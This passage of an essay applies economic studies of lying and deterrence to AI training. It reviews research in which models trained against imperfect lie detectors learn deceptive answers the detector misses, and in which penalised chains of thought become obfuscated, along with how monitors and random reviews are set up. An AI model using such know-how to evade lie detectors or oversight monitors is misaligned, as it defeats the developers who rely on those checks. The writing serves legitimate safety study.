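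The penalty for lying in this game was lost business. After exposing a lie, investors with a fixed partner invested in the next round 16% of the time, compared with 58% when they had not exposed one. Investors with changing partners showed no statistically significant reaction.

A rough calculation from the average rates shows why managers with a fixed partner kept some lies and dropped others. Their investors invested after 73% of two-star claims and 92% of three-star claims, so claiming the third star raised the investment rate by about 20 percentage points. Exposure lowered the rate by about 42 points in the next round. Weighted by the chance of exposure, that loss was 42 points for a manager with no stars, 28 with one and 14 with two. Claiming three stars with only two was therefore the only one of these lies with an expected gain, provided the investor forgave the manager after one round,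 and it was also the detectable lie that persisted most.

In other versions of the game, two managers competed for one investor. Competition did not reduce any of the four kinds of lie, with or without reputation. It did let investors punish an exposed liar by moving to his rival, and investors who kept the same two managers earned 180 tokens per round, compared with about 155 with one manager. A version with no fixed end gave similar results, so the lying did not depend on players knowing the game would soon end.

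### What replaced the detectable lies

*The Way People Lie in Markets* (2023), the published version of the study, concludes that people replace detectable lies with deniable ones. The frequencies only partly fit this conclusion, because deniable lies did not become more common. The next table covers all managers in the versions with one manager per investor, except the few who understated their stars.

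| Stars held | Partners | Truth | Deniable lie | Detectable lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Changing | 29.8% | 43.9% | 26.3% |
| None | Same | 56.5% | 40.8% | 2.6% |
| One | Changing | 28.1% | 44.7% | 25.6% |
| One | Same | 50.1% | 46.2% | 2.7% |

Detectable lies fell by about 23 percentage points in both cases and true announcements rose by 27 and 22 points, so on balance the truth replaced the detectable lies.

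Different people played the two versions, so these totals cannot show what any one manager would have done in the other version. Some may have moved from detectable lies to deniable ones while others moved from deniable lies to the truth. The share of managers who announced three stars only when it was true, and otherwise told only deniable lies, rose from 8.6% to 47.4%. The simplest explanation is that many managers who would otherwise have told both kinds of lie gave up the detectable ones and kept telling the deniable ones.

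Investors earned almost the same despite the drop in lying, averaging 154.7 tokens with changing partners and 154.9 with a fixed partner. With full knowledge of the cards, they would have earned about 165. Investors with a fixed partner believed three-star claims again, but they distrusted two-star claims, investing after 73% of them, compared with 97% when a computer announced the number truthfully. Refusing to deal with an exposed liar also reduced investors' earnings, because investing was profitable on average.

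Deniable lies also became smaller. Among managers with no stars, reputation cut claims of two stars from 40.4% to 24.3% and raised claims of one star from 3.5% to 16.5%. No card could expose either claim, but an investor who faces the same managers repeatedly can look for patterns. An honest manager announces fewer than two stars half the time, so the chance that he never does in five rounds is 3%. Tergiman and Villeval note that an investor who never hears a one-star announcement should become suspicious.

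The drawn cards provide much less evidence. If a manager says "two" whenever he has two stars or fewer, a star will be drawn after 43% of those claims, compared with 67% if they were all true. An investor would need about 25 such claims to catch him 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, which would take nearly the whole game. The faster test works because everyone knows the odds of the cards. A developer can seldom run an equivalent test, because nobody knows in advance how often an agent's programs should pass their tests.

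### Smaller lies when nobody can check

Many people lie by less than they could even when no lie can be exposed. In *Lies in disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2013), participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher rolls, so nobody could tell whether any one participant had cheated. The group's reports still show how much lying took place, because a fair die lands on each number a sixth of the time. If 20% of people always claimed the highest-paying number and everyone else told the truth, that number would make up 33% of reports. If the second-best number also appears too often, some people must have lied without claiming the maximum.

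Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that about 20% of participants lied as much as possible and 39% were honest. That leaves roughly 40% who told a partial lie. The chance of being caught and the penalty were both zero for lies of every size, so neither can explain the partial lies.

A partial lie may instead look more honest. Gneezy and colleagues tested this by comparing participants whose true numbers the experimenter could see with participants whose numbers were private. Claiming the maximum was the most common lie, but partial lies were more frequent when the numbers were private.

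An invented example shows how a wish to seem honest could produce this result. Suppose 72 people roll a die in private and earn the number they report in dollars. About 12 people roll each number. Among those with low rolls, 12 falsely claim a six and 4 falsely claim a five, so half of the reported sixes and a quarter of the reported fives are false. If a liar would pay $4 to avoid being known as a liar, and proportionally less to avoid mere suspicion, claiming a six is worth 6 − 0.5 × 4 = $4 to him and claiming a five is worth 5 − 0.25 × 4 = $4. He therefore gains nothing by claiming a six instead of a five.

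If the experimenter can see the rolls, every liar is identified. A false six is now worth $2 and a false five $1, so anyone who still lies claims a six. A person who rolled a three does better by telling the truth. In this example, making the rolls visible reduces lying but also removes any reason for liars to claim less than a six. Gneezy and colleagues also found more partial lying when the best outcome was less likely. That fits the same account, because fewer honest people then report the best outcome, which makes anyone who reports it look more suspicious.

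An experimenter who can see the truth detects small and large lies equally well, so these results fit the earlier point that detection makes lies smaller only if larger lies are more likely to be caught.

Fear of losing money and the wish to seem honest can also affect lying differently, as they did in the investment game. When partners changed, a manager caught lying lost little besides the investor's good opinion. Yet 83% of managers who lied told at least one lie that a card could expose, and with competition the figure was 97%. Tergiman and Villeval conclude that managers cared much more about the material consequences of exposure than about how they looked. The die-rolling participants seem to have cared about appearances even though nobody could punish them. Repeatedly dealing with strangers for profit may have weakened that concern in the managers, but the experiments differ in too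 many ways to be sure.

Applying this to an AI model is an inference. A model in training can behave as if it cared about its image even if it doesn't. If its verifier tends to flag surprising claims, training will favour moderate ones, whether or not they are true.

### Evasions and vague claims

People can also mislead without saying anything false, which makes the size of the lie, x, zero. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, studied this in three experiments with 3,615 participants. A sender usually knew whether a hidden colour was red or blue, and earned more if a receiver chose red. The receiver earned more for choosing correctly. When the colour was blue, the sender could tell the truth or mislead the receiver in one way, which depended on the group: a direct lie, a false claim not to know the colour, a partial truth, or silence. Because some senders did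 not know the colour, a receiver could not be certain that an evasive sender was hiding anything.

Senders deceived less often when they could do it only by lying directly than when they could use a partial truth, silence or feigned ignorance, though the difference from feigned ignorance was not statistically significant. Receivers were most likely to choose red, the option that paid senders more, after a direct lie, and senders if anything expected this. Some senders therefore passed up money to avoid lying outright.

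In another experiment, Alempaki and colleagues told senders that the receiver would later learn what they had done. The gap between direct lies and evasions shrank, so evasion appealed to senders partly because it protected their image. But senders still used partial truths more often than direct lies. Alempaki and colleagues attribute some of the remaining difference to a dislike of stating a falsehood, separate from any dislike of deceiving.

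Each sender had only one way to deceive, so the results show how willing people are to use each method, but not how many direct liars would switch to evasion if a verifier began to catch them. Such a switch could be harmful, because partial truths persuaded more receivers than silence or feigned ignorance did, and evasion sometimes left the players worse off than direct lies did. A developer who measured only how far statements were from the truth would record a switch to partial truths as a gain in honesty.

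Some vague claims may still be worth tolerating. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) models a sender who knows the quality of something, a number between 0 and 1, and wants the receiver's estimate of it to be as high as possible. The receiver wants an accurate estimate and loses the square of any error. She can pay to check whether a claim is true, but this does not tell her the quality itself.

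Suppose that all qualities are equally likely and that a check costs 25/288, or about 0.087. In one equilibrium, senders with a quality above 0.5 truthfully claim to be in that range. Those below 0.25 falsely make the same claim. Those in between say truthfully that their quality is between 0.25 and 0.5. The receiver's estimates are as follows:

| Claim | Result of the check | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
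| Above 0.5 | True | 0.75 |
| Above 0.5 | Not checked | 0.54 |
| Above 0.5 | False | 0.125 |
| Between 0.25 and 0.5 | Not checked | 0.375 |

If senders are indifferent to risk, the receiver checks 40% of the high claims. A liar then gets an average estimate of 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.375. The middle group gets the same estimate with its vague claim, so nobody in that group gains by lying. The receiver never checks the vague claim, because even learning the exact quality would reduce her squared error by only about 0.005 on average, far too little to justify a check.

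In this model, only the senders with the lowest quality still tell large lies. The middle group gives a vague but true answer. When all qualities are equally likely, Sadakane and Tam find that the best equilibrium for the receiver has the same three groups, except that the top group makes precise claims. In Min and Ederer's model, by contrast, vagueness makes lie detection useless. The results differ partly because some vague claims reveal more than others. "Between 0.25 and 0.5" rules out three quarters of the possibilities, while "either ready or not ready" rules out none.

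The threat of a check deters the middle group because the receiver mistakes a caught liar for a sender of the lowest quality. A sender of quality 0.4 who is caught lying gets an estimate of 0.125. If the check revealed his true quality, he would get 0.4 and lose nothing by lying. Sadakane and Tam therefore find that, at the same cost, a check that reveals only whether a claim is true serves the receiver better than one that reveals everything. A developer does not have to choose between deterring lies and learning the true quality if the training program subtracts a penalty from a caught liar's reward.

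### Language models that break their word

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had twenty agents compete in a game about shared resources. All ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents could build industry or weapons, attack their neighbours, and announce whom they planned to attack next. An announcement counted as a lie if the agent's next action did not match it. These lies included bluffs (threatening an attack and doing nothing), diversions (naming one target and striking another) and backstabs (promising peace and then attacking).

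Agents lied in 44% of their announcements when the prompt did not mention lying, and in 65% when it gave them permission to lie. Nearly all of these lies were bluffs and diversions. Backstabs made up about 0.4% to 2% of announcements in every condition. In some runs, the agents also had a reputation memory, a summary of how reliably each neighbour had kept its word. This left the overall lie rate almost unchanged but made backstabs even rarer.

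This result resembles the one from the investment game, where reputation removed the most blatant lies, but here the chance of exposure cannot explain it. The summary compared what each agent announced with what it then did, so a bluff counted against an agent's record just as a backstab did. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that backstabs may be rare because of fear of retaliation, or because of patterns the model may have picked up from its training data. The mix of lies also changed for reasons unrelated to detection. When the agents learned how much of the shared resource was left, diversions fell and bluffs rose, while the lie rate stayed between 65% and 70%.

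A mismatch between word and deed is also not always a lie. An agent may have meant to attack and then dropped the plan because the situation changed by the next turn. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar problem. It tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six games in which players announce a move and then choose one in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. But Shi and colleagues had assigned the announcements, so the models broke promises they had not chosen to make, mostly without acknowledging it in their written reasoning.

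Neither experiment varied the chance that a particular lie would come to light. Tergiman and Villeval's game could be used to test this, with language models as the managers. Showing one card leaves every false claim of two stars deniable. Showing two cards would expose that claim every time if the manager had no stars, and a third of the time if he had one. The only lie that could never be exposed would be a claim of one star by a manager with none. Models that switched from claiming two stars to claiming one would be adapting to the check, whereas if they announced their true number, the better check would have made them more honest.

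Such a test would show how a model responds to what its prompt says about the checks. It would not show what the model would learn if the same checks determined its reward, because prompting doesn't change the model's weights.

Suppose 60% of an agent's tests pass, and it writes 1,000 reports in training. It claims 90% in 500 reports, gives the true figure in 490, and writes only "testing went well" in the other 10. With the ten-test verifier and the rewards used earlier, the false figure earns −2.36 on average and the true figure earns 0. If the verifier never flags the vague reports, and three in ten of them lead to a release worth 10 units, they earn 3 on average. Training will therefore make vague reports more common, although they began as only 1% of the total.

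Experiments with prompted agents can show which evasions a model already uses, and so which ones a reward could strengthen, but not how common those evasions would become. That depends on how much reward each one gets. For example, if the company refused to release any program without a stated pass rate, the vague report would get a reward of 0, the same as the true figure.

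## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect lie detector

A model that loses reward whenever a detector flags a lie may learn to tell the truth or to tell lies the detector misses, which researchers call obfuscation. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) produced both results in one experiment by changing how often the detector caught lies.

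The DolusChat dataset contains about 65,000 short conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, a finance chief asks an app's AI model whether anything unusual has happened with the app's content recommendations. The log shows that a glitch made the app recommend unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports this and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts information in the conversation.

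The detector is a probe that reads the model's internal states, called activations, and estimates the probability that an answer is deceptive. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples. They could adjust its sensitivity by changing the probability above which it flags an answer. It caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, about 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%, and more than 99% only when it wrongly flagged over 10%.

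The experiment imitates a company with cheap reviewers, who prefer a lie they fail to notice, and expensive reviewers, who recognise lies and reject them. The expensive reviewers see only the answers that the detector flags. The experiment replaces both groups with fixed rewards of 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it catches. A lie therefore earns 1 more than the truth if the detector misses it and 2 less if the detector catches it.

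### Learning from fixed pairs or from the model's own attempts

The model learned from comparisons between pairs of answers. A random draw picked the winner of each pair, and the answer with the higher reward was more likely to win. A lie the detector missed beat a truthful answer 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave report that a caught lie won 5% of the time, but their formula gives 12%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research organisation, FAR.AI, also gives 12%.

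Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training a model on these results. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the winning answer in each fixed pair more likely and the losing answer less likely. The model doesn't write its own answers during this training, so it has little chance to discover new kinds of lie.

GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, trains the model on its own answers. A separate reward model first learns from the comparisons to predict which answers win. The model in training then writes eight answers to each question, and the reward model scores them. A lie of a kind that the detector tends to miss can get the highest score of the eight.

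GRPO also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which was mostly honest. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities for its answers have changed. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

### When the model became honest and when it didn't

After GRPO training, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers if the detector's true positive rate was below roughly 70% to 75%. The detector used in training missed nearly all of these lies. An appendix puts this threshold nearer 60%, so its exact value is uncertain. With a true positive rate of 95%, about 8% of answers were lies, compared with 22% for the original model.

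With DPO, the share of deceptive answers rose gradually rather than jumping as the detector got worse, and it stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates.

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. When the detector's true positive rate was about 68%, setting the penalty's coefficient, β, below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while raising β reduced deception towards zero. When the true positive rate was about 91%, changing β had much less effect. For DPO, changing β made no significant difference.

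The lowest rates of lying are less certain than the large differences between rates. The 8% figure comes from 100 test prompts. A language model, GPT-4o, classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time. Some of the eight answers it labeled as lies may have been honest.

### Why catching most lies was not enough

If the detector catches a lie with probability p, the lie earns 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average. Cundy and Gleave use this formula to calculate that a lie earns −0.4 when p is 80%. An honest answer earns 1, so lying and honesty earn the same on average when p = 1/3. This break-even point is calculated from their rewards and is not one of their findings. Honesty should have earned more at any higher detection rate, yet the model still lied in most of its answers at rates about twice as high.

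The model learned from comparisons instead of the raw rewards, which moves the break-even point slightly. A lie wins 73% of comparisons when the detector misses it and 12% when the detector catches it, so it wins half overall when p is about 38%. The next table applies both calculations to three of the trained models.

| Training | True positive rate | Average reward for lying | Comparisons a lie wins | Lies after training |
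|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |

In the top row, lies earned less than the truth and lost most comparisons, but the model lied almost every time.

GRPO's scoring explains a little more of the gap. In its standard form, GRPO rescales scores within each group, which caps the effective penalty. Suppose seven of eight answers are truthful and one is a lie, and the reward model reproduces the three rewards exactly. The lie's rescaled score is +2.6 if the detector missed it and −2.6 if the detector caught it, even though the original penalty for a caught lie was twice the gain from a missed one. That raises the break-even point to 50%, which is still well below 70%.

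The most likely explanation, inferred from these results, is that training selects the lies the detector misses. The true positive rate is an average over the lies in the dataset, but the model can tell different ones. Suppose the detector catches three quarters of a model's lies 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time. It then catches 70% of lies overall, and lying earns an average reward of −0.1. But the easily caught lies earn −0.7 on average and the others earn 1.7, which is more than the truth earns. Training makes the easily caught lies rarer and the others more common until the detector catches only 10% of the lies the model still tells.

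On this account, the outcome depends on how often the detector catches the most profitable lie the model can find. Cundy and Gleave note that under DPO, the lie rate stayed much closer to the share of comparisons in which the lie was preferred. This fits the account, because a model that learns only from fixed pairs has little opportunity to find the most profitable lie.

The economic models of avoidance describe a similar adjustment, but in them the liar spends effort or money on concealment. For a model in training, the nearest equivalent is the KL penalty, since telling an unfamiliar kind of lie means moving away from the starting model. When β is small, avoidance adds almost no penalty.

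Because of this selection, a developer who bases penalties on a measured detection curve would have to remeasure that curve during training, using the lies the model actually tells.

### Why the most accurate detectors still worked

Even a detector that catches 95% of lies misses some, and Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the strategy with the highest reward is still to tell those lies. One reason the model didn't is that the reward model had few examples of missed lies to learn from. Among the 58,500 training pairs, a detector with a true positive rate of 57% missed about 25,000 lies, while one with a rate of 95% missed about 2,900.

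Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation with a stronger reward model that learned from the exact rewards. At a true positive rate of 70%, the reward model identified about 55% of the missed lies as ones that would earn a reward of 2, and the trained model lied in about 90% of its answers. At a true positive rate of 88%, the reward model identified about 35% of the missed lies, and the trained model lied in about 25% of its answers. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest change alone could cause so large a drop in lying.

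The mathematics of the KL penalty suggests why the change could be so sharp. If training reached the best possible trade-off between reward and the penalty, then

odds of lying after training = odds before × e^(r/β),

where r is how much more reward a lie earns than the truth. Suppose a model starts by telling a certain kind of undetected lie once in 1,000 answers, and β is 0.1. If r is 0.5, the lie ends up in 13% of answers, and if r is 0.9, in 89%. Doubling β to 0.2 brings the second figure down to 8%. These numbers are invented, and real training may stop short of the optimum, but they show how a small improvement in a detector or in the KL penalty could have a large effect.

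With the stronger reward model, the trained model became honest only when the detector's true positive rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% with the ordinary reward model. More capable systems might therefore need more accurate detectors, because their reward models would learn a detector's weaknesses from fewer examples.

### Heavier penalties and random reviews

A heavier penalty would discourage more kinds of lie. If a caught lie scored −10 instead of −1, a lie with a 10% chance of detection would average 0.8, less than the truth. But the comparisons limit this effect, because a caught lie can do no worse than lose every one. The heavier penalty would cut a caught lie's chance of winning from 12% to almost zero, which lowers the break-even detection rate only from 38% to 32%.

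A penalty applied directly to the reward has no such limit. Hollinsworth and colleagues summarise experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who subtracted reward when a probe detected deception. This could lead to obfuscation, but a strong enough KL penalty or a large enough probe penalty prevented it. The result supports heavier penalties, although no penalty can deter a lie that the detector never catches.

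Random reviews, like the random thorough checks described earlier, would avoid the selection problem, but they can take far more labour. In an example from Cundy and Gleave, a tenth of 120,000 answers are lies, and the developer trains a detector on only 300 of them. The detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. Finding the 300 lies and reviewing everything the detector flags takes 18,000 expensive reviews.

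If the developer spread those 18,000 reviews at random, they would cover 15% of the answers. By Cundy and Gleave's formula, lying would then earn an average of 1.55, more than the truth. The figure printed in their paper is 1.475. Using the detector reduces the average to −0.4, but only while the model doesn't adapt to the detector. Random review alone would take slightly more than 40,000 reviews to make every kind of lie earn less than the truth.

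### Larger models and unmeasured sizes

Cundy and Gleave trained models with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and found that size had no clear effect. Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. They used a variant of GRPO and kept the distance from the starting model roughly constant. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest model to 14% for the largest.

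When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, the larger models' reward models were better at favouring undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the larger models still lied less because they were more honest before reinforcement learning began and the KL penalty kept them close to that starting point, so the improvement may depend as much on an honest starting model as on the detector. They also warn that some developers may let models move further from the starting point than these experiments allowed.

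Hollinsworth and colleagues compared models by measuring undetected deception at a single strict cut-off. The more sensitive setting used in training might have flagged some of the lies counted in the 14% figure, so the figure doesn't mean that the largest model had learned to fool the detector in 14% of its answers.

A detector's accuracy also depended on the examples used to train it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on other models' answers, then used it on the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers. At its most sensitive settings, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful answers. A developer relying on the accuracy measured on the original examples would expect far fewer false alarms.

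Neither study shows whether the lies that remained after training were large or small. DolusChat includes both exaggerations and fabrications, but the results count every deceptive answer equally, so a model that replaced fabrications with slight exaggerations would show no improvement. The tests of AI verifiers found that larger lies are not always easier to catch, so the undetected lies were not necessarily small.

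Measuring this would require a dataset in which each answer misstates a number by a known amount. After training, researchers could compare the sizes of the model's remaining lies with the sizes of lies told by a model trained without a detector. If the remaining lies were mostly small, the higher risk of being caught in a large lie would have worked as its supporters expect. If the lies were as large as before but of a kind the detector rarely catches, the case for changing the checks would be stronger.

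### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of deception. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied such monitors at OpenAI and penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to earn reward by cheating on a task. Cundy and Gleave report that the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, and Hollinsworth and colleagues call the result obfuscated reasoning.

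Baker and colleagues put the monitor directly into reinforcement learning, whereas Cundy and Gleave used their detector only to label the comparisons. Cundy and Gleave also knew whether some answers were truthful or deceptive, and could reward truthful ones. If a developer penalises only the reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty without changing what it does.

A monitor that does not affect the reward does not create this incentive. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a chain of thought may contain information that training rewards a model for leaving out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. If the developer also penalises such reasoning, the penalty may not have its intended effect, and she may lose the evidence too. Cundy and Gleave similarly advise anyone who uses a detector in labelling to keep a separate monitor out of training, to check whether the model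 has adapted.

A separate monitor helps less if it misses the same lies as the detector used in training. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of lies, and training leaves only lies that the first one misses. The second still catches 80% of those if the detectors' errors are independent, but none if both miss the same lies. Two probes trained on the same examples could easily be closer to the latter case.

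### How developers use monitors

OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score its work. They also recommend penalising models that try to exploit their test environments. A developer who followed both recommendations would base penalties on the model's actions and keep its reasoning as separate evidence.

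Developers have sometimes broken this separation by accident. During some training of recent OpenAI models, graders that influenced the reward had access to the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this did not damage monitoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several similar errors at Anthropic. One error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The effect of such an error depends on whether the graders gave lower scores to reasoning that revealed misconduct, which the percentage doesn't show.

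OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

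This decline doesn't show that Astra learned to obfuscate its reasoning by being trained against a monitor. OpenAI's earlier study *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. Astra's design may also differ from its predecessors'. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing it down. The experts it cites worried mainly that other companies might extend the technique, and did not claim that looping had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

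Detectors that read activations can also fail for reasons other than a penalty. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376, worse than guessing, after training that did not use the probes. The paper argues that such a score does not prove information about the truth has disappeared. A probe may have learned to recognise the answer that the instructions call for. Such a probe looks accurate when the instructions call for the truth and scores below chance when they call for a lie.

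This doubt applies less to Cundy and Gleave's results, because they changed the detector's true positive rate while keeping the other settings fixed. They also ran each answer through the original model and applied the detector to that model's activations, so changes in the trained model's internal states cannot explain why the detector missed its lies.

OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors as alarms. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 first screens activity with probes, then sends a random 5% of the activity they clear for further review. OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go directly to an AI reviewer.

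A 5% chance of review would be far too low to deter lying under Cundy and Gleave's rewards, but it can still be useful as an alarm, which may need to catch a problem only once. If a model misbehaves 50 times in a way that the probes always miss, there is a 92% chance that the random sample will include at least one of those cases, though the reviewer must still recognise the misbehaviour.

OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now checks how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour both during training and before release. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI systems for deception, will also assess OpenAI's claim that training did not give its models an incentive to subvert oversight, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have access to training data, selected versions of the models and records of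 what the monitors flagged. It plans to publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for those conclusions.

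## Telling small lies from honest mistakes

An agent that reports a 90% pass rate when the true rate is 88% may be lying, or it may have read the log of an earlier run. A verifier finds the same two-point gap in both cases. A gap of 70 points is much harder to explain as a mistake. Heavy penalties for small lies therefore also fall on honest agents that made a mistake or whose accurate reports set off a false alarm.

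### Deterrence after false alarms

If the verifier has a false alarm rate f, honest agents also lose fs on average under a flat sanction s, so only the difference, (p(x) − f)s, deters lying. In the earlier example, where the verifier flags 6% of small lies and 5% of honest reports, deterring a lie that gains 0.1 requires a sanction of 9.4. An honest report then loses 0.47 on average, nearly five times the gain from the lie. If 100 of 1,000 reports contain such a lie, the verifier flags 6 lies and 45 honest reports, so 88% of the penalties fall on honest agents.

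The problem shrinks quickly as detection improves. The next table keeps the gain at 0.1 and the false alarm rate at 5%.

| Share of lies flagged | Sanction needed | Average loss per honest report |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9.4 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| 60% | 0.07 | 0.004 |

A second check protects honest agents but requires a much larger penalty. Suppose the verifier rechecks every flagged report and penalizes only those that fail twice. If the two results are independent, it penalizes 0.36% of lies and 0.25% of honest reports. The average loss on an honest report falls from 0.47 to 0.23, but the penalty needed rises from 9.4 to about 91, and penalties this rare and heavy make a training signal noisy.

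Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) explain that, in the standard theory, punishing an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as letting a guilty one go. In their experiment, however, wrongful punishment weakened deterrence more than wrongful acquittal did, according to *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues, 2015). Lando has also questioned the theory, and Garoupa and Rizzolli have criticised his argument in turn (Rizzolli and Saraceno, 2013).

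For an AI system, how a false alarm affects the incentive to lie depends partly on which statement sets it off. If an agent makes ten claims and considers lying about one, it risks false alarms on the other nine whether or not it lies. Those false alarms lower its reward but don't change its incentive to lie.

### Mistakes that an exact check finds

Comparing a report with the full test log removes sampling noise, but it doesn't show whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake. Suppose honest agents make random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, as often too low as too high, and a liar makes the same errors but adds 2 points. To keep false alarms at 5%, the developer has to ignore overstatements of up to 3.3 points. The check then catches the liar 26% of the time. It would catch a liar who added 10 points almost every time.

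Averaging over many reports makes lies easier to detect because honest errors cancel out. If the developer averages the gap over ten reports, she can flag any average above about 1 point with the same 5% false alarm rate, and she catches the two-point liar 94% of the time. This works only if honest errors average out to zero. An agent that always forgets to count skipped tests overstates its results every time without intending to deceive, and averaging can't distinguish it from a liar.

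Penalising such an agent in training may still be useful, because it makes the careless habit less common. The penalty does more harm when the agent cannot avoid the error, because training then rewards whatever escapes the check, such as a vaguer statement or none at all.

### Judges who fear punishing the innocent

Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that the size of a fine affects the chance of conviction if courts convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. A heavier penalty makes a wrongful conviction worse, so judges demand stronger evidence and convict less often. Economists had long treated the fine and the chance of conviction as separate choices, in which case it can be best to monitor rarely and impose the maximum penalty for every offence. If the two are linked, maximum penalties for everything may encourage crime, and Andreoni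 concludes that the penalty should fit the offence.

*Criminal procedure*, a set of lecture notes from the Prague University of Economics and Business, sets out the model. Let L₁ be a judge's loss from punishing an innocent person, L₂ the loss from letting a guilty one go, and g the probability of guilt given the evidence. The expected loss is (1 − g)L₁ from punishing and gL₂ from acquitting, so the judge punishes when g is at least L₁/(L₁ + L₂). A larger sanction raises L₁, which raises this threshold.

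In the following invented example, L₂ is 10, L₁ is s²/10, and g is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

| Sanction | Probability of guilt the judge requires | Cases punished | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 20 | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 30 | 90% | 10% | 3 |

The expected penalty peaks at a sanction of 10, so harsher punishment beyond that deters less. If letting the guilty person go were four times as bad (L₂ = 40), the peak would be at a sanction of 20, so graver offences should carry heavier sanctions.

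The reversal occurs because L₁ grows faster than the sanction, s. If L₁ equalled s, the expected penalty would keep rising, but more and more slowly. According to *Criminal procedure*, a harsh enough penalty will make crime more attractive if judges are more risk-averse than offenders. That does not show that actual penalties are that harsh.

This reluctance to punish would matter most for small lies, because letting one go usually does little harm and it could plausibly be an honest mistake. Yet the penalty schedule that deters every lie can punish small lies most heavily.

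Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people behave as Andreoni predicts. Feess and colleagues let one participant take money meant for a charity and let another fine him if the money was gone. In some rounds, money that nobody took still had a 50% chance of disappearing. In those rounds, tripling the fine cut the share of participants who imposed it from 58% to 31%. When money could not disappear by chance, the share fell only from 86% to 83%. When it could, the higher fine reduced taking from 34% to 27%. Taking would have fallen to 12% if participants had imposed the higher fine as often as the lower one.

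Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, found that the quality of the evidence affected punishment but the size of the sanction did not. Each participant faced only one size of sanction. Baumann and Friehe suggest that varying the sanction for the same person, as Feess and colleagues did, may draw attention to its size.

*How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) studied trials at London's Old Bailey from 1772 to 1871 and found that juries convicted more often after punishments became milder. Abolishing the death penalty for an offence raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points, according to AEA's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). The chance rose by about 5 points when the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts to America. These penalties were far more severe than a fine, and *Criminal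 procedure* notes that the effect should be weaker for fines than for prison.

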